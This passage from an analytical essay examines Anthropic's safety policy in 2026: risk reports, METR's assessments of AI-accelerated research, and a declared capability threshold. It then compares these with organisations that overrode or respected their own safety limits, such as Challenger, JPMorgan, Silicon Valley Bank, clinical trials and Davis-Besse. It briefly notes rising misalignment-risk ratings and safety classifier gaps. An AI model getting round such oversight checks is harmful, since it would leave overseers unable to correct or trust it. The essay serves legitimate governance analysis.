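Anthropic's policy almost certainly did not require it to hold Mythos back. Version 3.0 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for hacking. The old policy had listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment, but Anthropic removed the reference in Version 3.0 without explanation. Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic no longer thought hacking likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic described the changes in its April 2 update as minor. The two promises to delay would not have applied either, because they cover only models that can double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic had not said that Mythos could.

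The decision supports Karnofsky's view that people who take the danger seriously will act on it without a binding rule. Anthropic acted voluntarily and lost sales as a result, and a policy based on fixed thresholds had missed the danger entirely. However, Anthropic could keep training and using the model while restricting access to it, so the decision is little evidence of whether the company would stop training. Because the restriction was voluntary, Anthropic also had no set criteria to meet before lifting it.

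### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, in which it argued that no pause was needed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes what had changed. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because its best tests no longer gave it much information.

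Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers are central to the ASL-3 protections, which version 3.0 had promised to maintain unconditionally. A company can evidently fall short of even a modest promise that it fully intends to keep.

The disclosure is also the best argument for the new system. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be skeptical of these reports, because the company was revealing alarming things it did not have to.

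The report disclosed less about automated research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the threshold. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

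Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but with an estimate this uncertain, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold, while readers of the private one would have thought it was only just below. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had likewise accepted the February report's conclusion about the risk but not the argument for it.

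This fits poorly with Karnofsky's expectation that honesty would come more easily once a declaration no longer forced a halt. By August a declaration no longer did, yet Anthropic still chose the more reassuring wording. It may have trusted its best estimate, which was below 2. Or it may have had other reasons to avoid the declaration, such as the attention it would attract shortly before a stock market listing.

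### How METR measured the acceleration

METR published a broader study on the same day. A small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

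The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't judge which figure deserves the most weight and largely have to trust METR's judgment on this threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason for secrecy, but Anthropic had offered transparency as the replacement for its promise to pause.

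*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model to show what doubling the rate of progress requires. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each normally contributes one unit a year and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must contribute three units, triple their usual amount, to double the total from two to four. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates a speedup of two to three times.

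Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so a two- to threefold speedup needs four to nine times as much work. Ideas get harder to find, and Cotra guesses that the speedup now needs about ten times as much. Anthropic's employees informally put their own speedup at about twelve, up from a median of two in a February survey about Opus 4.6. METR has found that people are poor judges of their own speedup, but a change that large is hard to dismiss altogether.

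### The declaration of November 10

By July, Anthropic had changed the wording of the threshold again. In February, the threshold was met if Anthropic determined that a model "could compress" two years of progress into one. Under the July version, as Cotra describes it, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. This amendment, at least, did not weaken the policy, because the new threshold is easier to trigger: an expectation is enough.

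Anthropic used that part of the definition. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's two reviews appeared on November 5, and Cotra argued the next day that the company had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

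Relying on its expectations let the company act early, which is the purpose of a warning threshold, without saying that its August statement had been wrong or out of date. The choice of document may also have mattered, because a company that leaves an important risk out of a securities filing can be sued by shareholders, while its safety policy exposes it mainly to criticism. Investors may therefore have got a clearer answer than the safety policy alone would have produced, although the timing doesn't prove that the filing, or METR, caused the declaration.

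The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Version 3.0 attached these undertakings to the threshold:

- complete significant "moonshot" research projects on security;
- keep and analyze comprehensive records of AI development inside the company;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- make its internal attacks on its own safeguards more effective than its public reward program;
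- report on all of this, with a review by at least one independent outside expert.

Anthropic was already doing much of this. It had launched the security projects by April, and METR had reviewed two of its risk reports. The main change is that outside review is now compulsory. Before reaching the threshold, Anthropic could treat such reviews as pilots and stop them. Now it must arrange one whenever it publishes a significantly redacted report on a model this capable. Judging by METR's experience, nearly all reports on such models will be redacted that heavily.

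Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay seems to apply. The first requires clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, but OpenAI's and Google's models are too close to Anthropic's for that. The second requires strong evidence that all such rivals can show they have contained the risk, but OpenAI says it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation.

Under version 2.2, the same level of ability would have required security that Karnofsky thought Anthropic could reach only by pausing, perhaps for years. The company might have avoided this requirement by pointing to its rivals, but it would have had to do so openly and press the US government to act. It removed that obligation less than nine months before it declared the threshold met.

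Anthropic still publishes what it thinks every company should do at this point. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even states could not steal its weights, and that no insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from its own security standard in May 2025, but it now recommends that the whole industry guard against them. It has promised to state in its risk reports how far it falls short of these recommendations, and the next report is due by mid-February 2027.

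## When have organizations overridden limits they had set themselves?

Anthropic changed its rules in public. An organization can also leave a limit in place and find a way around it. Official investigators have reconstructed three such decisions: NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, JPMorgan Chase's handling of a trading limit in 2012, and Silicon Valley Bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2022. All three involved numerical limits, which should be harder to argue away than a description of what an AI model can do.

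### Challenger, January 1986

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of segments, and a pair of rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. If hot gas burned through both rings, NASA could lose the shuttle and its crew. Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised its work.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes a "launch constraint" that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed in July 1985. He did so after engineers found that a main O-ring on an earlier flight had never sealed and that hot gas had damaged the backup ring too. Under NASA's definition, the constraint should have kept the shuttle on the ground until someone fixed the problem or justified believing it wouldn't recur on the next flight. Mulloy had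 the authority to waive the constraint, and he waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's final flight.

Thiokol's engineers proposed the other limit only on the evening before the launch, when they advised NASA not to fly with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. This was advice, not a standing rule. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that NASA's written limit was an air temperature of 31°F, and Teitel, a spaceflight historian, writes that the launch pad was at 36°F that morning. On those figures, NASA did not break its written temperature rule.

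The forecast on January 27 was for about 26°F at the planned launch time. Cold stiffens rubber, and a stiff ring is slower to fill the gap that opens in a joint at ignition. In bench tests in 1985, Thiokol had squeezed rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. A ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, and one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. The flight at 53°F had also left far more soot behind its O-rings than usual. But a flight at 75°F had left some soot too, which seemed to be evidence against temperature as the cause. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

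The record of past flights could have helped him. The Rogers Commission found that the managers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F in no obvious pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, it becomes clear that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage to O-rings |
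|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis.

Four Thiokol executives made the crucial decision during a break in a teleconference with Marshall. More senior NASA officials made the final decision to launch without hearing about the dispute. A colleague at Marshall had suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, but Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, chose not to. Late that night Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about the weather facing the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference.

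Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, had presented the advice not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by it, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. He said that with that limit, NASA might not be able to launch until April.

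Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. A joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its own engineers "to accommodate a major customer".

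### Who had to prove what

On January 27, Marshall's managers pressed Thiokol to show that its hardware was not ready to fly, whereas NASA normally expected a contractor to show that it was. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the Rogers Commission. He said he didn't realize the reversal until several days after the meeting.

The engineers couldn't have met the new standard even with much better data. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the seals had held on the day of the accident. A proof that cold seals always fail would therefore have been wrong.

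The evidence barely changed during the half-hour break. When Thiokol rejoined the call, it still called the effects of temperature a concern and the data inconclusive. Under NASA's usual rule-out standard, that would have kept the shuttle on the ground, but that evening it was enough for a launch. Nobody announced the change, and perhaps nobody intended it, which made it difficult to challenge.

Something similar happened a few hours later. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, and Rockwell, which built the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, feared that pieces would hit the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company considered the launch unsafe. One of those managers said he told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's director of shuttle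 engineering did not take this as a recommendation against launching.

The commission agreed that Rockwell's position was ambiguous, but it criticized NASA for appearing to require proof of danger. Rockwell's wording is close to the phrase "cannot rule out", which AI companies use. An expert can use such a phrase to object, while a manager with a schedule to keep takes it as a routine caveat. A safety framework avoids this misunderstanding only if it specifies what must happen when someone uses the phrase.

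### How damage became normal

The decision came partly from one tense evening and partly from the years NASA and Thiokol had spent accepting damage that the design was supposed to prevent. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches, the Rogers Commission reported. Engineers later calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. They treated this margin of about 5% as acceptable.

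In April 1985, hot gas eroded a ring in one of the nozzle joints to a depth of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. This damage led Mulloy to impose the launch constraint.

The leak test that engineers ran on the joints before each flight was making matters worse. It used pressurized gas, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from heat. Engineers raised the pressure twice to make the test more reliable. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase, and to 88% after the second.

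In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why he had proposed this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy rejected the request, but staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed anyway, five days before the launch. As a result, the final reviews did not list the constraint as open.

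Feynman compared these decisions to Russian roulette. Managers took each safe return as a sign that the risk was lower, but six safe flights under a waived constraint were weak evidence of that. If each flight had carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 53% chance of all six returning safely.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarizes her idea that people come to redefine an anomaly as normal in small steps over time. She saw the same process in NASA's acceptance of foam strikes on the shuttle's wings before the loss of Columbia in 2003.

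Vaughan also concluded that NASA's managers had largely followed the safety rules, contrary to the common belief that they had knowingly broken them to keep to their schedule. She had expected to find such misconduct when she began her research. The waivers were an official procedure, and formal reviews had accepted the erosion at each step. NASA's engineering culture also required numbers, which Boisjoly couldn't supply on the evening before the launch.

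The commission judged the managers more harshly. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, it believed they had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's account seems closer to how Mulloy saw his own conduct, since weeks after the accident he still maintained that the launch had violated no launch criteria and needed no waiver. But her account can't excuse everything, because NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and Aldrich did not know about this one.

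Vaughan's explanation is the more worrying of the two for anyone relying on a pause commitment. A company can dismiss a manager who breaks rules, but it is harder to stop a conscientious team from relaxing a cutoff slightly after each harmless release, documenting every change, until the cutoff is far from the original.

### JPMorgan, 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely it seems that companies will repay their debts. One trader's positions were so large that competitors called him the London Whale.

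The office had a limit on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. A one-day VaR of $95 million at the 95% level means that the portfolio is estimated to lose more than $95 million on only one day in 20. VaR does not measure how much more it could lose on that day. In January 2012 the office's limit was $95 million, and the whole bank's was $125 million.

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the record of a 2013 hearing by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office and the bank as a whole exceeded their value-at-risk (VaR) limits in January 2012 as the office's traders added to their positions. By January 27, the office's VaR was $132 million, 39% above its limit.

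Risk managers asked the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, to raise the bank-wide limit temporarily to $140 million, explaining that the investment office would soon have an improved VaR model. Dimon answered by email, "I approve." The bank's model reviewers approved the new model at the end of the month, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million without the traders having to sell anything.

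The office had started work on the model before the breach, and banks have good reasons to improve their models. But the office's own staff developed this model, and they pressed for quick approval while the office was over its limit. The model also ran on spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data into them by hand.

JPMorgan's internal task force later found an error in the spreadsheet formula for measuring how much prices moved. It should have divided each change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum, which halved the result. A move from 100 to 110 would appear as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. Smaller measured movements produce a lower VaR, though the task force could not determine how much of the fall came from this error.

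In February, another of the bank's risk measures projected that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, and a key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the traders kept adding to their positions after February, but the bank should have investigated the projection.

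JPMorgan withdrew the new model in May and went back to the old one. It is unclear whether the old model would have prevented the losses. The new model removed one warning, but the traders kept trading despite many others. From January to April the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, so its managers were already used to exceeding limits.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2022

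Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that the bank's parent company had about $212 billion in assets at the end of 2022, and that 94% of its deposits were uninsured. The bonds were very unlikely to default, but their market value would fall if interest rates rose, because investors could then buy new bonds that paid more.

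The bank measured this danger with the "economic value of equity", the present value of what it owned minus the present value of what it owed. It set a limit on how far this figure could fall if interest rates changed sharply. The bank had breached its long-term limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review. Supervisors also knew about the problem. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mentions a report for the last quarter of 2021 that noted the breach.

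In April 2022, with interest rates rising rapidly, the bank could have sold some of its long-term bonds or bought protection against further increases. Its managers instead changed the model to assume that depositors would likely keep their money in the bank for longer. Low-interest deposits that stay for years become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, which offsets part of the loss on its bonds.

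As a simplified example, suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $90 of deposits, leaving $10 of equity. The assets have a duration of four years, so they lose about 4% of their value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. The table shows the effect of a two-point rise under two assumptions about the deposits.

| | Deposit duration of 1 year | Deposit duration of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of assets | $8.00 | $8.00 |
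| Fall in the value of deposits owed | $1.80 | $5.40 |
| Loss of equity | $6.20 | $2.60 |
| Loss as a share of equity | 62% | 26% |

With a limit of 30%, this bank goes from a serious breach to full compliance without any change in its bonds or deposits.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the parent company) calls the real change "poorly supported". The managers had a consultant's study and some analysis of their own, but many of the deposits were too recent to show how long customers would stay. Depositors also tend to leave sooner when rates rise, because they can earn more elsewhere.

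The full board may not have known about the breaches. Its risk committee received reports of them, but the board's statement of how much risk it would accept did not include the measure. The chief risk officer left in April 2022, the month of the change, and the bank did not fill the post until December. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no adjustment for risk.

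The review reports that one director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, but it contains no exchange about this decision as vivid as those at Thiokol or JPMorgan. The bank also began failing its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. Managers described the 30-day shortfall as merely "operational", and supervisors accepted that description.

That shortfall was about $18 billion at the end of August. In October the managers changed assumptions in this test as well, reducing the amount the bank needed by about $8 billion and $5 billion. Supervisors planned to examine the changes in 2023.

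Meanwhile, the bank had been removing its protection against rising interest rates because its managers had become more worried about rates falling. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10. California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning.

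Changing the assumption removed a reason for the bank to act in April 2022, when it could probably have reduced its exposure at a lower cost. The run also happened because the bank depended on large, uninsured depositors who talked to one another, and because it was poorly prepared to borrow in an emergency.

### Three ways past a limit

| | Challenger | JPMorgan | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
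| Limit | A launch constraint, and advice not to launch below 53°F | VaR of $95 million | Fall in economic value of equity |
| Evidence | Forecast of 26°F | VaR of $132 million | Model over its limit as rates rose |
| Who decided | Four Thiokol executives, then Marshall's managers | The investment office, model reviewers and top executives | The bank's managers |
| How they got past it | Reversed the advice | Replaced the measure | Changed an assumption |
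| Result | Seven deaths | Loss of at least $6.2 billion | Bank failure |

Reversing the advice was the easiest of these moves for others to notice. Thiokol had already sent NASA its charts with the 53°F recommendation, and more than a dozen people had heard the engineers defend it. Anyone who asked Boisjoly would have learned that he still disagreed.

JPMorgan's new model was harder to question because the lower VaR made the portfolio look less risky. A careful reader could still have noticed that VaR had fallen by 50% and asked what the traders had sold. Silicon Valley Bank's change was even harder to spot because the limit and the name of the measure stayed the same. A director would have had to ask how long the model assumed customers would keep their deposits at the bank.

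Each of these moves can be justified. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide against it, and a bank that never updated its assumptions would soon be measuring the wrong thing. These three cases are suspicious because each change came when a limit stood in the way and made that limit easier to satisfy. The same people might not have accepted equally thin evidence for a change that made the limit stricter. Silicon Valley Bank's managers, for example, probably would not have relied on the same deposit study if it had deepened the breach.

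AI companies can make all three moves. Safety advisers can withdraw a recommendation to halt after a difficult meeting. A company can replace a test that its models now pass with a harder one that they fail, or it can revise its estimate of how much help an attacker would need. Google DeepMind's new definition of its biological threshold and Anthropic's lower cutoff in its virus trial may have been improvements, but both companies made these changes while their models were getting better at the relevant tasks.

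### The overrides that nobody investigates

Investigators chose these three cases because they ended in disaster. When an organization overrides a limit and nothing goes wrong, it usually has no reason to publish its emails, and no commission can make its managers testify. The cases therefore can't show how often organizations override their limits or how dangerous doing so usually is.

Suppose organizations face 1,000 decisions in which a limit stands in the way, and they override it in 200. If 2% of the overrides and 0.25% of the other 800 decisions end in disaster, there will be four disasters with an override and two without. Investigators who study only those six disasters will find an override in two-thirds of them, but they won't see the 196 overrides that did no harm. They can't calculate from the disasters alone that overriding a limit was eight times as dangerous as respecting it.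 They would find the same two-thirds if organizations overrode limits in two-thirds of all decisions and it made no difference to safety.

Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings. They missed the link between cold weather and O-ring damage, which was visible only when those flights were compared with the flights that had no damage.

The three investigations did happen to uncover some harmless overrides. Six shuttle flights returned safely after Mulloy waived the constraint, and Silicon Valley Bank survived for years with occasional breaches. The Rogers Commission questioned the decision to launch Challenger despite ice on the launch tower, but found that the ice did not cause the accident. If the O-rings had held, few people outside the program would have heard of Rockwell's worries about the ice.

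Hindsight distorts the record too. Two Marshall officials were on the same call with Thiokol on the afternoon of January 27. One thought the company was recommending a delay, while Reinartz heard only questions that needed an answer. The first interpretation may look obvious only because we know about the accident. The commission also thought it highly unlikely that senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, but some of the support for this came from officials who said so after seven people had died, when it would have been very hard to say anything else.

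Decisions to respect a limit can be just as hard to study. In 2024, NASA brought the Starliner capsule back from orbit without its crew. The capsule landed safely, so nobody can know whether the astronauts would have been harmed. An AI company that explained away a capability threshold might leave even less evidence. If the model then did no harm, the only sign might be a revised test or a new assumption in a document outsiders never see.

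## When have preset stopping rules held?

Medicine has good records of stopping rules that people followed, because researchers who stop a large trial early usually publish their reasons. They also decide beforehand how strong the evidence for stopping must be, and ask people with no stake in the treatment to judge it.

### Looking at the results early

A clinical trial compares people who receive a treatment with people who do not, often for years. Researchers want to know early if the treatment is causing harm, so they schedule interim analyses, or "looks", in which statisticians compare the groups while the trial is running.

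Each time researchers check the results of an unfinished experiment, they have another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Statisticians measure the difference between two groups in standard errors, a unit based on how much the difference would typically vary by chance. If a treatment does nothing, a single check will show a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. But researchers who check five times, and stop as soon as the difference passes 1.96, have about a 14% chance of stopping because of luck. This is lower than the 23% chance for five unrelated experiments because each check includes all the data from earlier ones.

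The Coronary Drug Project was an American trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s. At several early looks, men taking clofibrate had died at a low enough rate compared with men taking a placebo to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, a z-score of 1.96. The monitoring committee continued the trial anyway, and after five years about a fifth of the men in each group had died.

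A stopping boundary is a stricter cutoff that accounts for repeated looks at the data. According to Stata's documentation, statisticians calculate the boundary for each look so that the chance of a false alarm across the whole trial stays below a level they chose in advance. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one of the best-known sets of boundaries in 1979. For five equally spaced looks, their boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors.

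| Look | Share of the data | Boundary, in standard errors | Chance of passing it at that look if the treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | About 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | About 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | About 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | About 1 in 24 |

In raw numbers, the rule requires roughly the same excess of deaths at every look. If 60 extra deaths in one group would be convincing at the end of the trial, researchers also need about 60 to stop after a fifth of the data, when far fewer people have died, so only a dramatic effect can stop the trial that early. Because stopping early is so hard, the final boundary is barely stricter than the usual 1.96, and the early looks barely reduce the trial's chance of detecting a real effect.

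Statisticians also use simpler rules. Course slides from the University of Washington (2023) describe the oldest, the Haybittle-Peto boundary, which originally required an effect of 3 standard errors at every interim look and 1.96 at the final analysis.

### The Women's Health Initiative

In the 1990s, many doctors believed that hormone pills protected older women from heart disease. The US National Institutes of Health tested this in the Women's Health Initiative. In one of its trials, researchers randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and planned to follow them for an average of 8.5 years. They chose heart disease as the main measure of benefit and breast cancer as the main measure of harm, according to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*, a later analysis of the trial.

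An independent data and safety monitoring board reviewed the results every six months, using O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for stopping. The designers had made the boundary for breast cancer easier to cross than the one for benefit, because they had decided in advance that missing a real harm would be worse than stopping for a false alarm.

In 2000 and 2001 the board recommended telling the women that the pills probably weren't protecting their hearts, according to *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, an account of a similar Estonian trial. The board let its own trial continue because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. None of the results for individual diseases had crossed a stopping boundary.

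On May 31, 2002, the monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative hormone trial saw that breast cancer had crossed its preset stopping boundary. The trial's investigators reported in JAMA that July that the difference was 3.19 standard errors in the direction of harm, past the boundary of 2.32. Each year, about 38 of every 10,000 women on hormones developed invasive breast cancer, compared with 30 of every 10,000 on the placebo. A "global index", which combined the main diseases and deaths that the pills might cause or prevent, also pointed toward harm. The board recommended stopping, and the women stopped taking the pills in July, about three years early.

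The trial's designers specified the statistical test in advance, which mattered because a plain comparison gave a borderline result. *State of the evidence 2017* puts the increase in breast cancer by that comparison at 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 59%. Someone who wanted to continue could have asked for another year of data. The designers' test gave more weight to cancers that appeared later, since a pill is unlikely to cause a tumor that doctors find within months. The board didn't have to choose between the two tests after seeing the results. Long-term follow-up supports its decision. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* puts the increase at 28%, with an interval from 11% to 48%.

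Wyeth, which sold the pills as Prempro, had the most to lose but no say in the trial. The NIH ran it and the monitoring board advised the NIH, so Wyeth could not schedule the interim analyses, change the statistical test or delay the board's recommendation.

### When boards ignore the boundary

The boards that monitor clinical trials treat preset stopping boundaries as guides. Stuart Pocock and colleagues described an example in 2005, from a program of trials that tested the heart-failure drug candesartan in 7,599 patients. An early difference in deaths crossed the boundary for benefit, but the board chose to continue. By the end, the reduction in deaths had shrunk to 9%, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. If the board had stopped the trials at the boundary, doctors would have believed the benefit was much larger.

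Officials can also stop a trial before its results reach a boundary. In a second trial, the Women's Health Initiative tested estrogen alone in women who had had hysterectomies. The NIH ended it in February 2004 because the pills increased strokes and did not protect the heart, according to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*. The results had not crossed a boundary, and the board's members disagreed about whether to stop.

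This much discretion would be worrying in an AI company, where a chief executive who overrides a threshold may gain billions of dollars in sales, but a monitoring board gains nothing by continuing. The board also knows exactly how far the results are past the boundary, so its members have to explain to one another why they are making an exception.

### Hours to shut down

An American nuclear plant's operating license includes technical specifications, a list of conditions that must hold while the reactor runs. If one fails, the operators must restore it within a stated time or shut down the reactor. They typically have 72 hours to repair a broken backup generator, for example, and less time for more dangerous faults.

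The shift supervisor therefore only has to know that the generator is broken and that 72 hours have passed, and doesn't have to persuade anyone that the plant is unsafe. Operators who discover that they have skipped a required test also get a limited time to carry it out before they must treat the equipment as failed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can agree not to enforce a condition that requires a shutdown for a short time if shutting down would be more dangerous than keeping the reactor running, or would achieve nothing because the repair is nearly finished. The operator has to request this, justify it and describe how it will limit the risk in the meantime. The NRC puts its decision in writing, with an end date.

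Operators must also notify the NRC within hours when they begin a shutdown that their license requires. As a result, nuclear power has an unusual public record that includes the many uneventful occasions when people obeyed a limit as well as the accidents. The notifications also let the NRC notice a plant that never seems to need a shutdown.

### Davis-Besse

The license for Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, allowed no leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, the metal that holds in the cooling water. If operators found one, they had to shut down completely within 30 hours. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had strong reasons to think the plant was leaking, but nobody could check without shutting it down.

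*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the agency handled the risk of cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Nozzles are metal sleeves that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and engineers at other plants had found cracks in them. A crack running all the way around a nozzle could eject it and drain cooling water from the reactor. In August 2001 the NRC proposed that the 12 plants most at risk inspect their nozzles by December 31.

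By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only plant without an agreed date. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for March 30, 2002. The six other plants of the same design had inspected their nozzles, and all six had found cracks. FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine of Davis-Besse's nozzles were leaking.

NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by December 31. The director responsible wrote that without the inspections, the agency could not assure "adequate protection of the public health and safety". The agency's lawyers had no objection, and the draft went to the commissioners on November 21.

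The NRC never issued the shutdown order. Around November 27, a senior manager at the agency phoned FirstEnergy's president and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. By that afternoon, FirstEnergy had offered to shut down on February 16 instead of March 30, run the reactor 7°F cooler, limit maintenance on backup safety systems and assign extra staff.

About a dozen NRC staff debated the offer the next day and voted twice. In the first vote, three people wanted to issue the order rather than accept the offer. The manager running the meeting then asked whether they expected an ejected nozzle or another serious event before February 16. Everyone agreed this was unlikely, and the agency accepted the offer.

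The second question made it much easier to let the plant keep running. The NRC may shut down a plant when it lacks reasonable assurance that the plant is safe, but in the second vote the staff were, in effect, asked whether they expected an accident. Many NRC staff told the inspector general that they were unwilling to act against a plant without absolute proof of a violation. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch.

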